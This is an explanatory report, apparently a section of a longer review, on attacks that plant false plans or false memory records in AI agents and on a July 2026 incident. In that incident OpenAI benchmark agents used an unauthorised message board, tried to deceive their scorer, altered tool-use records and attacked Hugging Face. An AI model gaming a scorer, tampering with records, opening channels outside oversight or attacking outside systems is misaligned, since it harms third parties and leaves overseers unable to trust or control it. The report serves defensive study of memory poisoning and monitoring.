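These attacks are also evidence that stored plans influence agents, since the attacker changed only the plan. The studies of plan-following found that an agent may skip some of its own steps, but it may still carry out a harmful step that someone has added. The exact rates are less informative about current agents, because GPT-4o dates from 2024. Patlan and colleagues' early experiments suggested that stronger reasoning models might resist these attacks better.

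### False records in long-term memory

An attacker may not need direct access to the store, because agents save some of what they read. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with three designs of long-term memory on 1,227 cases, running each case five times. In each case, the attacker's text reached the agent through a user's message, a tool result or a message from another agent. The agent processed the text into memory, and a later task tested whether the agent acted on the false record.

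Without defences, the models did what the attacker wanted in 62.6% of cases on average. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 54.7%, and the newer GPT-5 had the highest, 66.9%, so more capable models were not necessarily more resistant. With clean memory, the models gave the correct response 94.4% of the time. Tool results and messages from other agents corrupted behaviour more often than messages from users did.

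Gao and colleagues compared attacks that used one openly harmful record, several records that were harmful only in combination, or a record that had no effect until a particular situation arose. The table gives the success rate of each kind of attack.

| Defence | All attacks | One openly harmful record | Harmful only in combination | Harmful only in a particular situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
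| None | 62.6 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Consistency check before storage | 20.1 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Another model judges each record before storage | 17.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| Combined defences | 10.7 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

Checking each record before storage works best when the harm is visible in that record, because the check has little to detect if the harm depends on other records or on a later task. The combined defences also filter out unusual records and give less weight to unreliable sources during retrieval. They lowered accuracy with clean memory by less than one percentage point, but a 10.7% attack success rate is still high if the attacker can keep trying. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about two-thirds of the time.

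An overseer who found the harmful records could repair most of the damage. When Gao and colleagues removed them, 89% to 96% of the corrupted responses became correct, depending on the kind of attack.

How freely an agent uses its memory also affects how vulnerable it is to false records. Dash and colleagues ran two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on the same model. Attackers got a false record into OpenClaw's memory in 34% of attempts and into Hermes's in 67%. Once stored, the record influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

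Hermes saves information more readily and loads its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. These features help Hermes remember a long project, but they also give a false record more chances to affect its behavior. Dash and colleagues used only one model and supplied some of the attacker's text directly instead of having the agent find it, so the difference between the agents is more informative than the exact rates.

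Success rates can also overstate or understate the harm an attack does. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that an earlier attack with a reported injection rate above 95% had been tested largely under idealised or controlled conditions. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) argues that a memory system can resist the attacker's answer and still become worthless, because false records displace genuine ones. The calendar agent might ignore a planted instruction to skip the tests and still fail to retrieve its own note about where the bug is.

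### The July 2026 incident

Agents can also build a harmful plan in a shared store without an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Many found a way to leave messages for one another, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

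OpenAI allowed two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist to investigate on its premises for six days. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

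Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the specified flaws. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. They spent most of their later work trying to find a way to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

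Agents passed the plan to one another as text. The agent that started the board handed its notes to PHASEONE[big], the investigators' name for a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

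PHASEONE[big] mostly assigned work on deceiving the scorer and was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. Other agents found the way in, divided the attack into areas and assigned agents to them. No single agent appears to have held the whole plan, although every part of it was explicit. An agent needed to know only its own assignment and enough of what was on the board to tell whom to ask.

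This division of work makes it harder to monitor agents one at a time. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. Someone who read only one such agent's actions might think it had made a mistake or given up. The messages used to recruit it make its purpose clear.

These messages affected newcomers much as text inserted by an attacker would. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they tended to help their peers. OpenAI also counts messages between agents among the causes of the incident.

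Deleting the shared text did not solve the problem. On 6 July, OpenAI had replaced the internal service that agents were using for an earlier board, which erased the messages, but agents had a new board within about two days. The research model had been in training while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Erasing the board removed one plan, but the tendency to create another remained in the model's weights.

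### Readable plans that nobody read

The agents wrote their messages in a dense but mostly intelligible shorthand, and many described their intentions openly in their chains of thought. OpenAI says the models were "highly explicit" there about trying to deceive the scorer. An overseer with access to the records could therefore have read the plan, but nobody at OpenAI followed it as it developed.

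OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using such a board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognize the significance of the messages. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company learned of the breach about a week after it happened.

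OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of chains of thought. It reports that its current system would have detected the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and improving its methods with hindsight, and the scope of the independent investigation did not include checking it.

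An earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June no one acted on the alarm. OpenAI's new procedure requires staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

Even after the attack, people could not read the whole record. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, and the model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and its analysis often reflected the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The model had also taken part in the incident, so they could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading. A live monitor would have to handle the same volume of text much faster.

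Monitoring also depends on accurate records. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had altered parts of their tool-use records. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, though they could not rule out subtler ones. The agents altered the records to fool the automated scorer and did not seem to be trying to alter their chains of thought.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This can be consistent with the investigators' finding if the monitors use different records from the transcripts the investigators reviewed. A readable transcript may still be inaccurate, so an overseer would benefit from comparing it with a log the agents cannot change.
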